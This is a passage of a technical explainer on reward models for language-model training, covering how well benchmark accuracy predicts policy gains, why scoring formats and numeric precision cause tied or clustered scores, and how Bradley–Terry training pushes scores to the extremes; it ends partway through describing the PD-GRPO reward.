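Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, although some have no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. In the simplest case, reinforcement learning pushes each response up or down by

push = probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score).

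If a reward model ranks two responses in the wrong order but scores both below average, training will usually make both less likely anyway. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also matters little, because the response's low probability keeps its effect on the update small.

Some reward-model errors can help training. Suppose that the best response deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and that the policy writes the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The average score is about −0.82. Training pushes the policy towards each response in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is about 0.16 for the mediocre response and 0.002 for the best one. The policy therefore moves quickly towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time.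 If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two requirements at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half credit for meeting either one sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both methods usually worked.

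This analysis suggests a more forgiving measure of accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues tested it by training four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a reinforcement learning method called RLOO. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to measure "true" quality. The forgiving version usually predicted how much the language models improved better than ordinary accuracy, but every version had a rank correlation with improvement below 0.4, and some were negative.

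Those accuracies were measured on the same prompts that the policies trained on, so the weak correlations can't be due to unfamiliar prompts. They might still be due to unfamiliar responses, because the policies didn't write the responses in the test pairs.

### How much the correlations can bear

Personalized RewardBench shows how easily one reward model can change the apparent link between accuracy and policy performance. Ma and colleagues used six scalar-head reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model judged whether the responses met each user's stated wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the judged results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are far too weak to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

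The most accurate of the six, InternLM2-7B, gave the best results in both settings. But the least accurate, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both, despite scoring only 49% to 59% on the benchmark. A developer who filtered reward models by accuracy would have discarded it. Leaving it out would raise the correlations to 0.70 and 0.90, but there is no good reason to do so.

The PPO runs also look unstable. Ma and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With Skywork's 8B reward model, the policy's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. A ranking based on such runs may depend as much on which runs happened to collapse as on the quality of the reward models.

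The table lists the main correlations between accuracy and results. The last column gives a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the number of reward models.

| Experiment | Reward models | Use | Correlation | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, all | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, strong group | 9 | PPO | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
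| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 (ranks) | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | 0.37 (ranks) | −0.63 to 0.91 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of 4 policies | RLOO | Below 0.4 (ranks) | Upper end below 0.8 |

The intervals assume the reward models are independent, but many share a base model or training data, so the real uncertainty is larger. Only the first experiment estimates the correlation precisely. The PPO results are compatible with anything from a negative correlation to a fairly strong positive one, and the gap between Frick and colleagues' 0.77 and the lower figures could be partly due to chance.

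### A filter or a target?

Accuracy is a reasonable first filter. It takes little compute to measure and is the best available guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling. Measuring it also identified the reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences. A very low score on a relevant test is a strong warning, although InternLM2-1.8B shows that even this can mislead.

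The case for treating accuracy as a target is much weaker. Among Malik and colleagues' nine strong reward models, an extra 19 points on the benchmark led to no visible improvement after PPO, and the three highest-scoring models of all 17 produced poor policies. Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely the scores are spread, which affects how fast a policy learns, or oversensitivity, the tendency to give equally good responses different scores. A developer choosing between two decent reward models would do better to do a short training run with each than to rely on a lead of a few points.

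A fairer test of whether accuracy is a good target would use perhaps 30 reward models built on the policy's own base model, with accuracies spread evenly from mediocre to excellent. Each would train several policies from different random seeds, with independent checks of quality throughout training, not just at the best checkpoint. Raising accuracy would be worth the effort if policies trained with more accurate reward models reached higher peak quality, or moved further from their starting point before quality fell. The policy would need plenty of room to improve, since otherwise the results could bunch together as they did around 60%.

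A second comparison would measure accuracy on responses that the policy generates at several stages of training. If that accuracy predicted the results and benchmark accuracy did not, the problem would be the fixed test set, and developers could fix it by updating the test pairs as the policy changes. If neither predicted them, ranking pairs correctly would be the wrong thing to measure. Finally, pairing each of several policies with reward models built on each of their base models would show whether the penalty for a mismatch is general or specific to Tulu and Llama.

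## How does a reward model's output format limit the scores it can give?

A reward model can rank responses well on a benchmark and still give many of them the same score. Both training and the output format can cause this. A model that writes a whole number from 1 to 10 can give only ten different scores, and in practice it may use only three or four. Even a scalar-head model, whose output looks continuous, can give only values that its numerical format can represent.

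### Recognising score collapse

Collapsed scores may fall on a few whole numbers, bunch near the top of the scale, or split into two clusters at its ends. The table shows illustrative scores for ten responses to one prompt.

| Pattern | Scores | Distinct values | Tied pairs | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 6 | 11% | 2.4 bits | 1.4 |
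| Pile-up | 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 4 | 47% | 1.4 bits | 0.7 |
| Polarised | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | 44% | 1.0 bits | 4.5 |

Counting distinct values is the simplest check, but it treats a score that appears once like a score that appears thousands of times. The tie rate and the entropy also reflect how often each score appears. Entropy is

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of responses with a given score. It is zero when every response gets the same score and 3.3 bits when a model uses ten scores equally often. The standard deviation is low for the pile-up but high for the polarised scores, so a wide spread does not rule out collapse.

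*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether rewording a prompt changes a model's verdicts, reports entropy because a model that answered "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. None of the 25 models tested came close to giving the same answer every time. On a five-point coherence scale, 13 models used all five points and 12 used four.

Counting only exact ties can also miss a problem. A model that outputs probabilities might score one response 0.998 and another 0.999, a difference too small to be of much use. Counting near ties, as *IdeaReward* does for differences below 0.1, catches these cases. Some near ties are expected, however. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two scores drawn at random fall within 0.1 of each other about 5.6% of the time. The near-tie rates of up to 8% for the project's own reward models are therefore little cause for concern.

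Developers should measure all of this within each prompt as well as across the whole dataset, because best-of-N and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt. A model that gave 9 to every answer to an easy question and 4 to every answer to a hard one would show a reasonable spread overall but would be useless for choosing between answers to the same question.

Some common statistics hide ties. One version of Kendall's τ, called τ_a, divides by the total number of pairs, while another, called τ_b, divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Suppose the true order of three responses, from best to worst, is a, b, c, and a reward model accepts a and b but rejects c. Then τ_a is 0.67 and τ_b is 0.82, although someone choosing at random between the accepted responses would pick the best one only half the time. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, compared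 five output formats on three models. A plain accept-or-reject verdict was the best format for two of the models by τ_b and the worst for two of them by τ_a.

### Written scores use only part of the scale

Gondara and colleagues had the three models score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, without written reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. Between 75% and almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five, perhaps because people also tend to write ratings as round numbers.

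Even 33 overstates how finely the models distinguished responses, since many of those values appeared very rarely. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels:

effective levels = 1 / (probability that two random responses get the same score).

A model that used ten scores equally often would have ten effective levels. The effective number of levels is less sensitive to the size of the test than a count of distinct values. When the researchers analyzed only a third of the responses, one such count fell from 37 to about 28, while the effective number of levels barely changed.

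The table gives the range across the three models. In the "fixed comparison" format, the model compares each response with one chosen response to the same prompt and gives one of five verdicts. In the tournament, it compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's score is its average estimated chance of winning. The last column shows how often the top-scoring response was also one that GPT-4 had rated highest. Picking a response at random would achieve this 36% of the time.

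| Format | Random pairs that tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |
| Fixed comparison | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% | 40–53% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 13.8–27.7 | 4–10% | 38–54% |

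The 0-to-100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the five-point scale but only two to three times as many effective levels. Only 10–14% of random pairs tie on this scale, but responses tie for the top score, where ties matter more, in 40–47% of prompts. This is because each prompt has about four responses, which gives several chances for a tie, and responses to the same prompt are often of similar quality.

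Finer scores are useful only if the extra detail reflects quality. The tournament has the fewest ties, but its choices agree with GPT-4's less often than choices made on the 0-to-100 scale. Gondara and colleagues attribute this at least partly to position bias. Their schedule always showed the first-listed response first, and one model picked that response in 67.5% of prompts with four candidates, compared with the 25% expected without bias.

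The format explains 97% of the variation in how often random pairs tie, and the model explains only 0.4%. Part of this is inevitable because a scale with K values must produce ties on at least 1/K of random pairs. After subtracting that minimum, the format explains 54% of the variation, and most of the rest depends on the combination of model and format. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how one model may use every score on a five-point scale while another gives only 3, 4 and 5.

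### Does a longer scale help?

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score the same responses on a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale. The responses came in preference pairs for 5,000 prompts, and the models scored each response separately. On average, the two responses in a pair received the same score 53% of the time on the five-point scale and 36% of the time on the ten-point scale. These tie rates are the published share of pairs in which the chosen response scored at least as high as the rejected one, minus the share in which it scored higher.

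The longer scale breaks more ties, but not always correctly. For Llama 70B, moving to a ten-point scale raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 11 percentage points and the share ranked wrongly by 4, a net improvement. For InternLM2.5 20B, the two shares rose by 17 and 18 percentage points, so the longer scale broke ties no better than chance.

Randomness in the scores probably contributes to this. Girrbach and colleagues had each model score every response ten times, sampling with some randomness. The most consistent models gave a response its most common score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. When most scores fall between 7 and 9, a random change of one point can reverse many rankings.

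A much longer scale may not help either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared scales of 9 and 99 points on RewardBench, always using the model's most probable score. With the longer scale, Llama-3.1-8B's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose from 17% to 20%.

### The likeliest score hides the others

Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Suppose it gives the Spain response a 55% chance of a 7, a 40% chance of an 8 and a 5% chance of a 6. The England response also has a 55% chance of a 7, but a 40% chance of a 6 and a 5% chance of an 8. The usual procedure picks the most likely token, so both responses get a 7 even though the probabilities favour the Spain response.

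The discarded probabilities contain useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi examined pairs of responses whose most likely scores tied on the nine-point scale. The average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, was higher for the better response in 72% of GPT-4o's ties and 69% of Llama-3.1-8B's, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the ties therefore came from using only the most likely score, even though the model's probabilities distinguished the two responses.

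### Reasoning makes the verdict nearly certain

Probabilities work less well as scores when they are nearly all close to 0 or 1. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported such a case in *RRC*. They trained a pointwise generative reward model on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data to write out its reasoning and then label a response's quality. They used the probability of the positive label as the score.

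| Probability of the positive label | Share of scores |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

The middle band covers 80% of the scale but contains fewer than one in eight scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's reasoning, which often determines the label before the model writes it.

Suppose that 70% of the critiques a model might write about the Spain response end by praising it and 30% end by rejecting it. The positive label is almost certain after a favourable critique and almost impossible after an unfavourable one. A single run therefore gives a score close to 1 or close to 0, never the 0.7 that would reflect the model's overall uncertainty. The score depends on which critique the model happens to write, so a second run may give the opposite score.

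The *RRC* figures don't include a matching model without reasoning, so they can't show how much of the polarisation the reasoning caused. Wang, Zhang and Choi made that comparison by measuring the standard deviation of a model's probability distribution over scores for each response, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, asking for a brief explanation before the score reduced the average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B.

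A question with only two possible answers can evidently polarise scores too, even without reasoning. Girrbach and colleagues asked models whether a response was good and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". The probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1. These scores also correlated much less well with graded ratings by people or GPT-4 than scores from a ten-point scale did.

### Checklists allow only a few totals

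Some reward models check a response against a list of yes/no criteria and add up the results. If the list has m criteria of equal weight, the total can take only m + 1 values, from none met to all met. For example, ten criteria allow 11 totals.

The totals also tend to bunch together. If a response has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten items, independently of the others, most totals are 9 or 10, and two random responses tie 31% of the time, which is equivalent to about three effective levels. If the chance is 50%, the tie rate falls to 18%, or almost six effective levels. In practice, items often overlap, so a response that fails one is more likely to fail others. In the extreme case, every response meets all the items or none, so every total is 10 or 0.

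Unequal weights allow more totals. A checklist for the football question might ask whether the response gives the right winner, the right date and the right city. With equal weights, the possible totals are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The Spain response gets 1 for the winner and the England response gets 2 for the date and city, which is also the wrong order under NVIDIA's guidelines. If the winner is worth 3 points and the other items 1 each, there are six possible totals, and the Spain response scores higher, 3 to 2.

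Grouping the items can have a similar effect. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria in a tree to train research agents, which are models that search the web and write answers with citations. For tasks with checkable answers, each item at the end of a branch is either met or not, and the results are combined up the tree into one score. Five items in a single list allow six scores. If two items form one branch and three form another, averaging within each branch and then between the branches allows 11. The extra scores are useful only if the weights implied by the tree make sense. In this example, each item in the smaller branch counts 1.5 times as much as each item in the larger one.

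### Lenient scores pile up at the top

A model may use only a few of the scores available to it. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, models often gave chosen responses an average above 8 on the ten-point scale, but some, such as Qwen2.5 70B, also gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8. The researchers suggest that most responses look strong when a model rates each one alone. Some high scores may also be deserved, since modern language models seldom write terrible answers. But when a decent answer gets an 8, the scale has little room left for better ones.

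Models differ in how lenient they are. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used several models to score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. The two GPT-OSS models used much of the scale, while the scores from Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B were heavily concentrated near 10. Since every model scored on the same scale, the format alone can't explain why some models' scores were so concentrated.

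Xie and colleagues had the same problem when they scored open-ended research reports. Their first method gave a report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion for failing, partly meeting or fully meeting it. About half of the resulting scores were close to 1, which made good and bad reports very hard to tell apart. The researchers suspected that the model scored reports too high because it had nothing to compare them with.

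They then had the model compare each report with one written by a stronger language model, scoring a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1. At this early stage, the agent's reports were consistently worse than the stronger model's, so nearly all of them scored 0. The scores were now bunched at the bottom of the scale instead of the top, and were no more useful.

A win-or-lose comparison with a reference response gives the policy's responses different scores only if some win and others lose. If the policy wins with probability p and there are no ties, two of its responses get different scores with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when the policy wins half the time, but only about 4% when it wins 2% of the time. A reference response about as good as the policy's own would therefore be more informative than an excellent one.

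The method that Xie and colleagues finally adopted keeps the strong reference but records how far each report falls short of it. The model sees both reports and scores each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. After combining these into totals between 0 and 1, they calculate

score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total).

If the reference gets 0.8, reports with totals of 0.6 and 0.7 score 0.43 and 0.47. The previous method would have counted both as losses, but this one gives the better report a higher score. For reinforcement learning, the researchers convert these scores into five reward levels, so the final reward is still coarse. They set four of the five levels at or above 0.425, where small differences between the agent's reports and the reference matter most.

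### Other models avoid high scores

LLM judges are often lenient, but not always. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 models with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. Only Llama 3.3 70B gave higher scores than the human markers, by 30 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the lowest scores, 189 points below the human markers.

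The models also compressed the scale from both ends. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since an essay with an exceptionally high mark from one marker will usually get a lower one from another. But the larger gap at the top fits with the models' generally lower scores. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, likewise notes several earlier findings that models favour the middle of a scale over its ends.

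The numbers on the scale can also affect where scores cluster. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) replaced a five-point scale with an unusual range, from 0.74 to 1.48, and converted both sets of scores to a common scale. For the smallest Gemma-3 model tested, with 4 billion parameters, 86% of scores moved by more than 20 points, compared with 45% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Qwen3.7-Plus was much steadier, with only 5% of its scores moving by more than 10 points. An average of 8 out of 10 may therefore depend as much on how a model uses that scale as on the responses.

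Prompt wording can shift scores without changing their order much. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* tried other prompts with the two GPT-OSS models and averaged 64 scores for each solution. The rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9. Subtracting a constant can correct a general shift in scores, but it can't separate responses that received the same score.

### Continuous scores and rounding

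Scalar-head models avoid most of these problems because they don't have to write their scores as text. In *IdeaReward*, general reward models with decimal scores tie far less often than the whole-number raters, whose tie rates are 40–60% or more. This holds whether the preferences come from peer reviews, citation counts or expert judgements.

A model that produces fewer ties can still rank pairs less accurately. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar-head model, can give very fine scores, but it has not learned to recognise a good research idea. It ranks only 50.4% of the peer-review pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that rates ideas according to a written prompt, scores 62.8% with half credit for ties.

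Scalar-head models almost always give different responses different scores, though Huang and colleagues state that they always do. The two scalar-head models trained for *IdeaReward* tie exactly on 0.63% and 0.70% of the peer-review pairs, or about 10 of 1,580, and on 0.57% and 1.14% of the citation-based comparisons. The paper doesn't explain these ties, but one possible cause is rounding.

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time. It keeps only about two or three significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers it can represent grows with their size.

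| Size of the score | Gap between neighbouring scores |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.031 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 |

Scores of 20.01 and 20.04 both round to 20.0 in bfloat16, so the responses tie. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, rounding would make about 0.9% of random pairs tie if the scores lie between 4 and 8, and about 3.5% if they lie between 16 and 32. The first figure is similar to the tie rates in *IdeaReward*, but this calculation does not establish that rounding caused those ties.

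The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, but rounding error also depends on their absolute size. In bfloat16, for example, adding 100 to scores of 2.0 and 1.8 turns both into 102.0. The penalty that Hong and colleagues tested keeps scores centred near zero, so it would also reduce ties from rounding.

Probabilities near 1 have a similar problem. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so any probability above roughly 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. A generative model that produces probabilities this high after its reasoning could therefore give many good responses the same score, even if the original probabilities differed slightly. Calculating the final score or probability in 32-bit arithmetic would avoid most of these ties with very little extra computation.

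## Why can training on preference pairs push scores to the extremes?

A preference pair records which response is better, but not how good either one is. The usual training loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's, so training pushes the two scores apart. On a bounded scale, the chosen response can end up at the top and the rejected one at the bottom, even when both are mediocre.

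### Why the gap keeps growing

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap d between the chosen and rejected scores. It falls as d grows, and the rate at which it falls is

push = 1 − σ(d).

This is also the probability that the model still gives to the wrong response.

| Gap d | Predicted probability | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
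| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

At a gap of 1, the preferred response already scores higher, but the push to widen the gap is still more than half as strong as at a gap of 0. The push then fades quickly but never reaches zero. If training could adjust the two scores directly, in small steps at a fixed learning rate, widening the gap from 5 to 10 would take about 144 times as long as widening it from 0 to 5. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can reach a gap of 10 sooner.

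*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and logistic regression has no finite solution when it can separate the data perfectly. If a scalar-head model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights in its scoring layer doubles every score gap and lowers the loss on every pair, without changing the order of any two responses. Each further doubling does the same. Reward models that predict a probability for each rating can face similar pressure, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of its own model.

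On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between two scores can't exceed 10. The loss on the football pair is lowest when the Spain response gets 10 and the England response gets 0, although a rubric might give them 5.0 and 2.0. The extreme scores keep the right order, so accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but a 10 no longer means a response is excellent.

### When more than two scores survive

A response that appears in several pairs may win some comparisons and lose others, which pulls its score in both directions. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) analyses the case in which people rank n responses to a prompt and the model's scores must lie between 0 and 1. Training maximises the sum, over all pairs, of

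U(score of the better response − score of the worse one),

where the function U sets how much credit a gap earns. Using log σ for U gives the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed.

The simplest choice is U(x) = x, which adds up the gaps themselves. With four responses scored r₁ to r₄, from best to worst, the six gaps add up to

3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄.

Raising r₁ or r₂ always increases this total, and so does lowering r₃ or r₄. The total is therefore highest when the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. For n responses, the score of the k-th ranked response has the coefficient n + 1 − 2k, so the top half goes to 1 and the bottom half to 0. If n is odd, the middle response's score doesn't affect the total.

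A strictly concave U gives less and less credit for each further increase in a gap, which can make it worthwhile to separate the middle responses from the ends. By symmetry, the best scores for four responses are then 1, 1 − a, a and 0, and the total is

U(1) + 2U(a) + 2U(1 − a) + U(1 − 2a).

Raising a from zero opens a small gap between the top two responses and another between the bottom two, but narrows three of the wide gaps. The total rises only if the slope of U at 0 is more than twice its slope at 1.

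| Credit for a gap x | Range of scores | Best scores for four ranked responses |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| log σ(x) | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| √x | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.82, 0.18, 0 |
| log x | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| log σ(x) | 0 to 10 | 10, 6.7, 3.3, 0 |

Strict concavity alone does not keep scores from collapsing to the extremes. Log σ is strictly concave, but it is nearly straight between 0 and 1, where its slope falls only from 0.50 to 0.27. If scores are limited to that range, four responses still get just two scores. Once the range is wider than about 1.1, the middle responses move away from the ends, and on a range of 0 to 10 the four scores are almost evenly spaced.

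*Reward Collapse* proves that longer rankings also leave clusters of scores at both ends when training uses log σ and scores range from 0 to 1. Comparing the slopes of log σ shows that each cluster contains at least 35% of the responses when the ranking is long. If scores range from 0 to 10, the minimum share that the same calculation guarantees at each end is less than 0.01%.

How developers collect comparisons therefore matters as much as the loss. NVIDIA's team generated two responses per prompt, so each response appears in only one pair, and training on that pair does not keep either score near the middle. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, so most responses both won and lost comparisons.

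### Identical scores for every prompt

The calculation for four responses uses only their ranks, not the prompt. *Reward Collapse* proves that once a model has fitted its training rankings as well as the scale allows, every prompt with the same number of ranked responses gets the same set of scores. With log x as the credit function, any four responses would get 1, 0.72, 0.28 and 0.

For some prompts this is clearly wrong. If one of four answers names the winner of Euro 2024 and the other three name the wrong country, sensible scores would be close to 1, 0, 0 and 0. Four good short stories might deserve scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Under the theorem, the worst of the good stories gets the same score as the worst of the football answers. The four scores for each prompt are still distinct, so this problem is different from score collapse, although the same training objective can cause both.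 The paper's remedy is to use a different U for different kinds of prompt, but the developer then needs to know in advance how widely the scores for each prompt should spread.

The theorem assumes that the network has enough parameters to fit every ranking and that training continues until it does. Training on ordinary human preferences often stops well before the model fits every ranking. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) trained five models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters for one pass through the data. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, the models ranked between 59% and 72% of the test pairs correctly. A model that gets more than a quarter of new pairs wrong after seeing each training pair once is unlikely to have fitted the training data fully.

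Cleaner labels make the assumption more realistic. The scalar-head models that Razin and colleagues trained on maths solutions ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. Repeated passes through a small dataset also bring training closer to the limit, because a large model can memorise a few thousand pairs.

### Two clusters in Llama 2's reward models

Meta saw scores split into two clusters in 2023, when it trained reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators chose between two responses and marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta added these ratings to the loss as a margin m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

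loss = −log σ(d − m).

With the margin, a gap must be m points wider to reach the same loss. For example, with m = 3, a gap of 3 still gets a push of 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary loss. Meta wanted the model to separate very different responses more than similar ones, and the margin slightly improved accuracy on clear preferences. But the scores also formed two clusters, which became more distinct with a larger margin. The extra separation didn't improve average accuracy, which was 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. Meta warned that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

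### How often reward models are nearly certain

In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) ran two published reward models on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's preference data. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each score gap into the probability that the chosen response is better.

| Probability that the chosen response is better | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model |
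|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 13.8% of pairs | 0.3% |
| 5% to 10% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% to 90% | 42.5% | 82.3% |
| 90% to 99% | 18.4% | 14.8% |
| 99% or more | 21.0% | 2.0% |

The Nemotron model gave one response at least a 90% chance of being better in more than half of the pairs, whereas the DeBERTa model did so in about a sixth. On its high-confidence pairs, the Nemotron model's choice matched the human choice 69% of the time, so it was overconfident, at least by these labels. The DeBERTa model's choice matched 94% of the time on its own high-confidence pairs. The two models differ in size and training, so the comparison can't identify the cause. Unfamiliar data could account for some of the difference, because confidence learned on one kind of preference may not carry over to another.

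Preferences can be near-certain even when scores form a single cluster instead of polarising. Xu and Kankanhalli show that if scores follow a bell curve, preference probabilities begin to gather near 0 and 1 once the variance of the scores exceeds 1. With a standard deviation of 3, about 60% of random pairs would have a probability below 10% or above 90%. The table shows that large score gaps are common in one widely used model, but it can't show whether that model's scores split into two groups.

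Large score gaps also make predictions sensitive to small changes in probability. Suppose a model gives response A a 98.01% chance of beating B, and B a 2% chance of beating C. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A about an even chance of beating C. If A's chance of beating B is 99.99% instead, its chance of beating C rises to 99.5% (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%). This two-point rise in the first probability widens the score gap between A and B from 3.9 to 9.2. Xu and Kankanhalli note that randomness in training or different training settings can change a probability by this much, and the change barely affects the loss.

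Xu and Kankanhalli tested this on policies by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences between a dog, a cat and a bird. The data fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second, and left out the third. Fairly small changes in the data could swing the trained model's answer to the third comparison from one animal to the other. The shift was more gradual when the fixed preference was 50%. Some swings occurred where the formula did not predict them, so biases in the original model or the difficulty of training probably contributed.

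### Gaps that stay close to zero

Qin and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In the models they trained for one pass, most score gaps clustered around zero, although GPT-4's ratings of preference strength ranged from negligible to very strong. To widen the gaps, they added margins based on these ratings, which raised accuracy on Anthropic's test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

They also tried a margin that needs no ratings. If a pair's gap is below the average for its batch, the loss uses that average as the margin. The smallest model's accuracy on Anthropic's data rose by 6.3 points, but all other gains across the five models and six datasets were below 2.5 points. Longer training with this method could make polarisation worse. If the average is treated as fixed at each step, every pair below it gets a push of at least 0.5, however wide its gap already is.

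These results show that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't always produce extreme scores in practice. A small model trained briefly on noisy preferences may barely separate good responses from bad ones.

### Polarisation in the Thinking Reward Model

The clearest recent case is the Thinking Reward Model, the image scorer that writes a checklist before giving a score from 0 to 10. Bai and colleagues first trained it on about 48,000 images with checklists and graded scores prepared by people and AI models. They then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 preference pairs to help it notice small differences in quality.

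In this second stage, the reward model is itself the policy. It evaluates the chosen image several times and the rejected image several times, never seeing both together. In the first version that Bai and colleagues tried, each pair of evaluations was compared using

M = σ((s⁺ − s⁻ − m) / τ),

where s⁺ is a score for the chosen image, s⁻ is a score for the rejected one, m is a margin and τ controls how steeply M rises. Each evaluation's reward was its average M against all the evaluations of the other image. A higher score for the chosen image always earned a higher reward, as did a lower score for the rejected one. The chosen images' scores rose during training and the rejected images' scores fell.

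If Bai and colleagues used GRPO for this version, as they did for the final one, it may have strengthened this effect. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a tiny difference in reward can produce a large advantage. Suppose the model scores the chosen image 9 and 8 and the rejected image 2 and 1, with τ = 1 and no margin. The evaluations that gave 9 and 1 earn 0.9994, and those that gave 8 and 2 earn 0.9983. GRPO normalises these rewards to advantages of about +1 and −1. Training then favours the 9 over the 8 almost as strongly as if the model had ranked the images wrongly. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient would be nearly zero at these scores.

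The evidence for the polarisation is a figure comparing score distributions after the two kinds of training. Bai and colleagues report no tie rate, entropy or accuracy for the Bradley–Terry version. The direction of the effect is clear and has a good mathematical explanation, but its size and how much it reduces accuracy are unknown.

### A reward that stops at a margin

Bai and colleagues replaced this reward with one that stops growing once the scores are far enough apart. They call the method pairwise dual-group relative policy optimisation, or PD-GRPO. The model evaluates each image eight times, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average scores of the chosen and rejected images. The reward for each evaluation with score s is

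- for the chosen image: 1 if s − μ⁻ > m, otherwise 0;
- for the rejected image: 1 if μ⁺ − s > m, otherwise 0.

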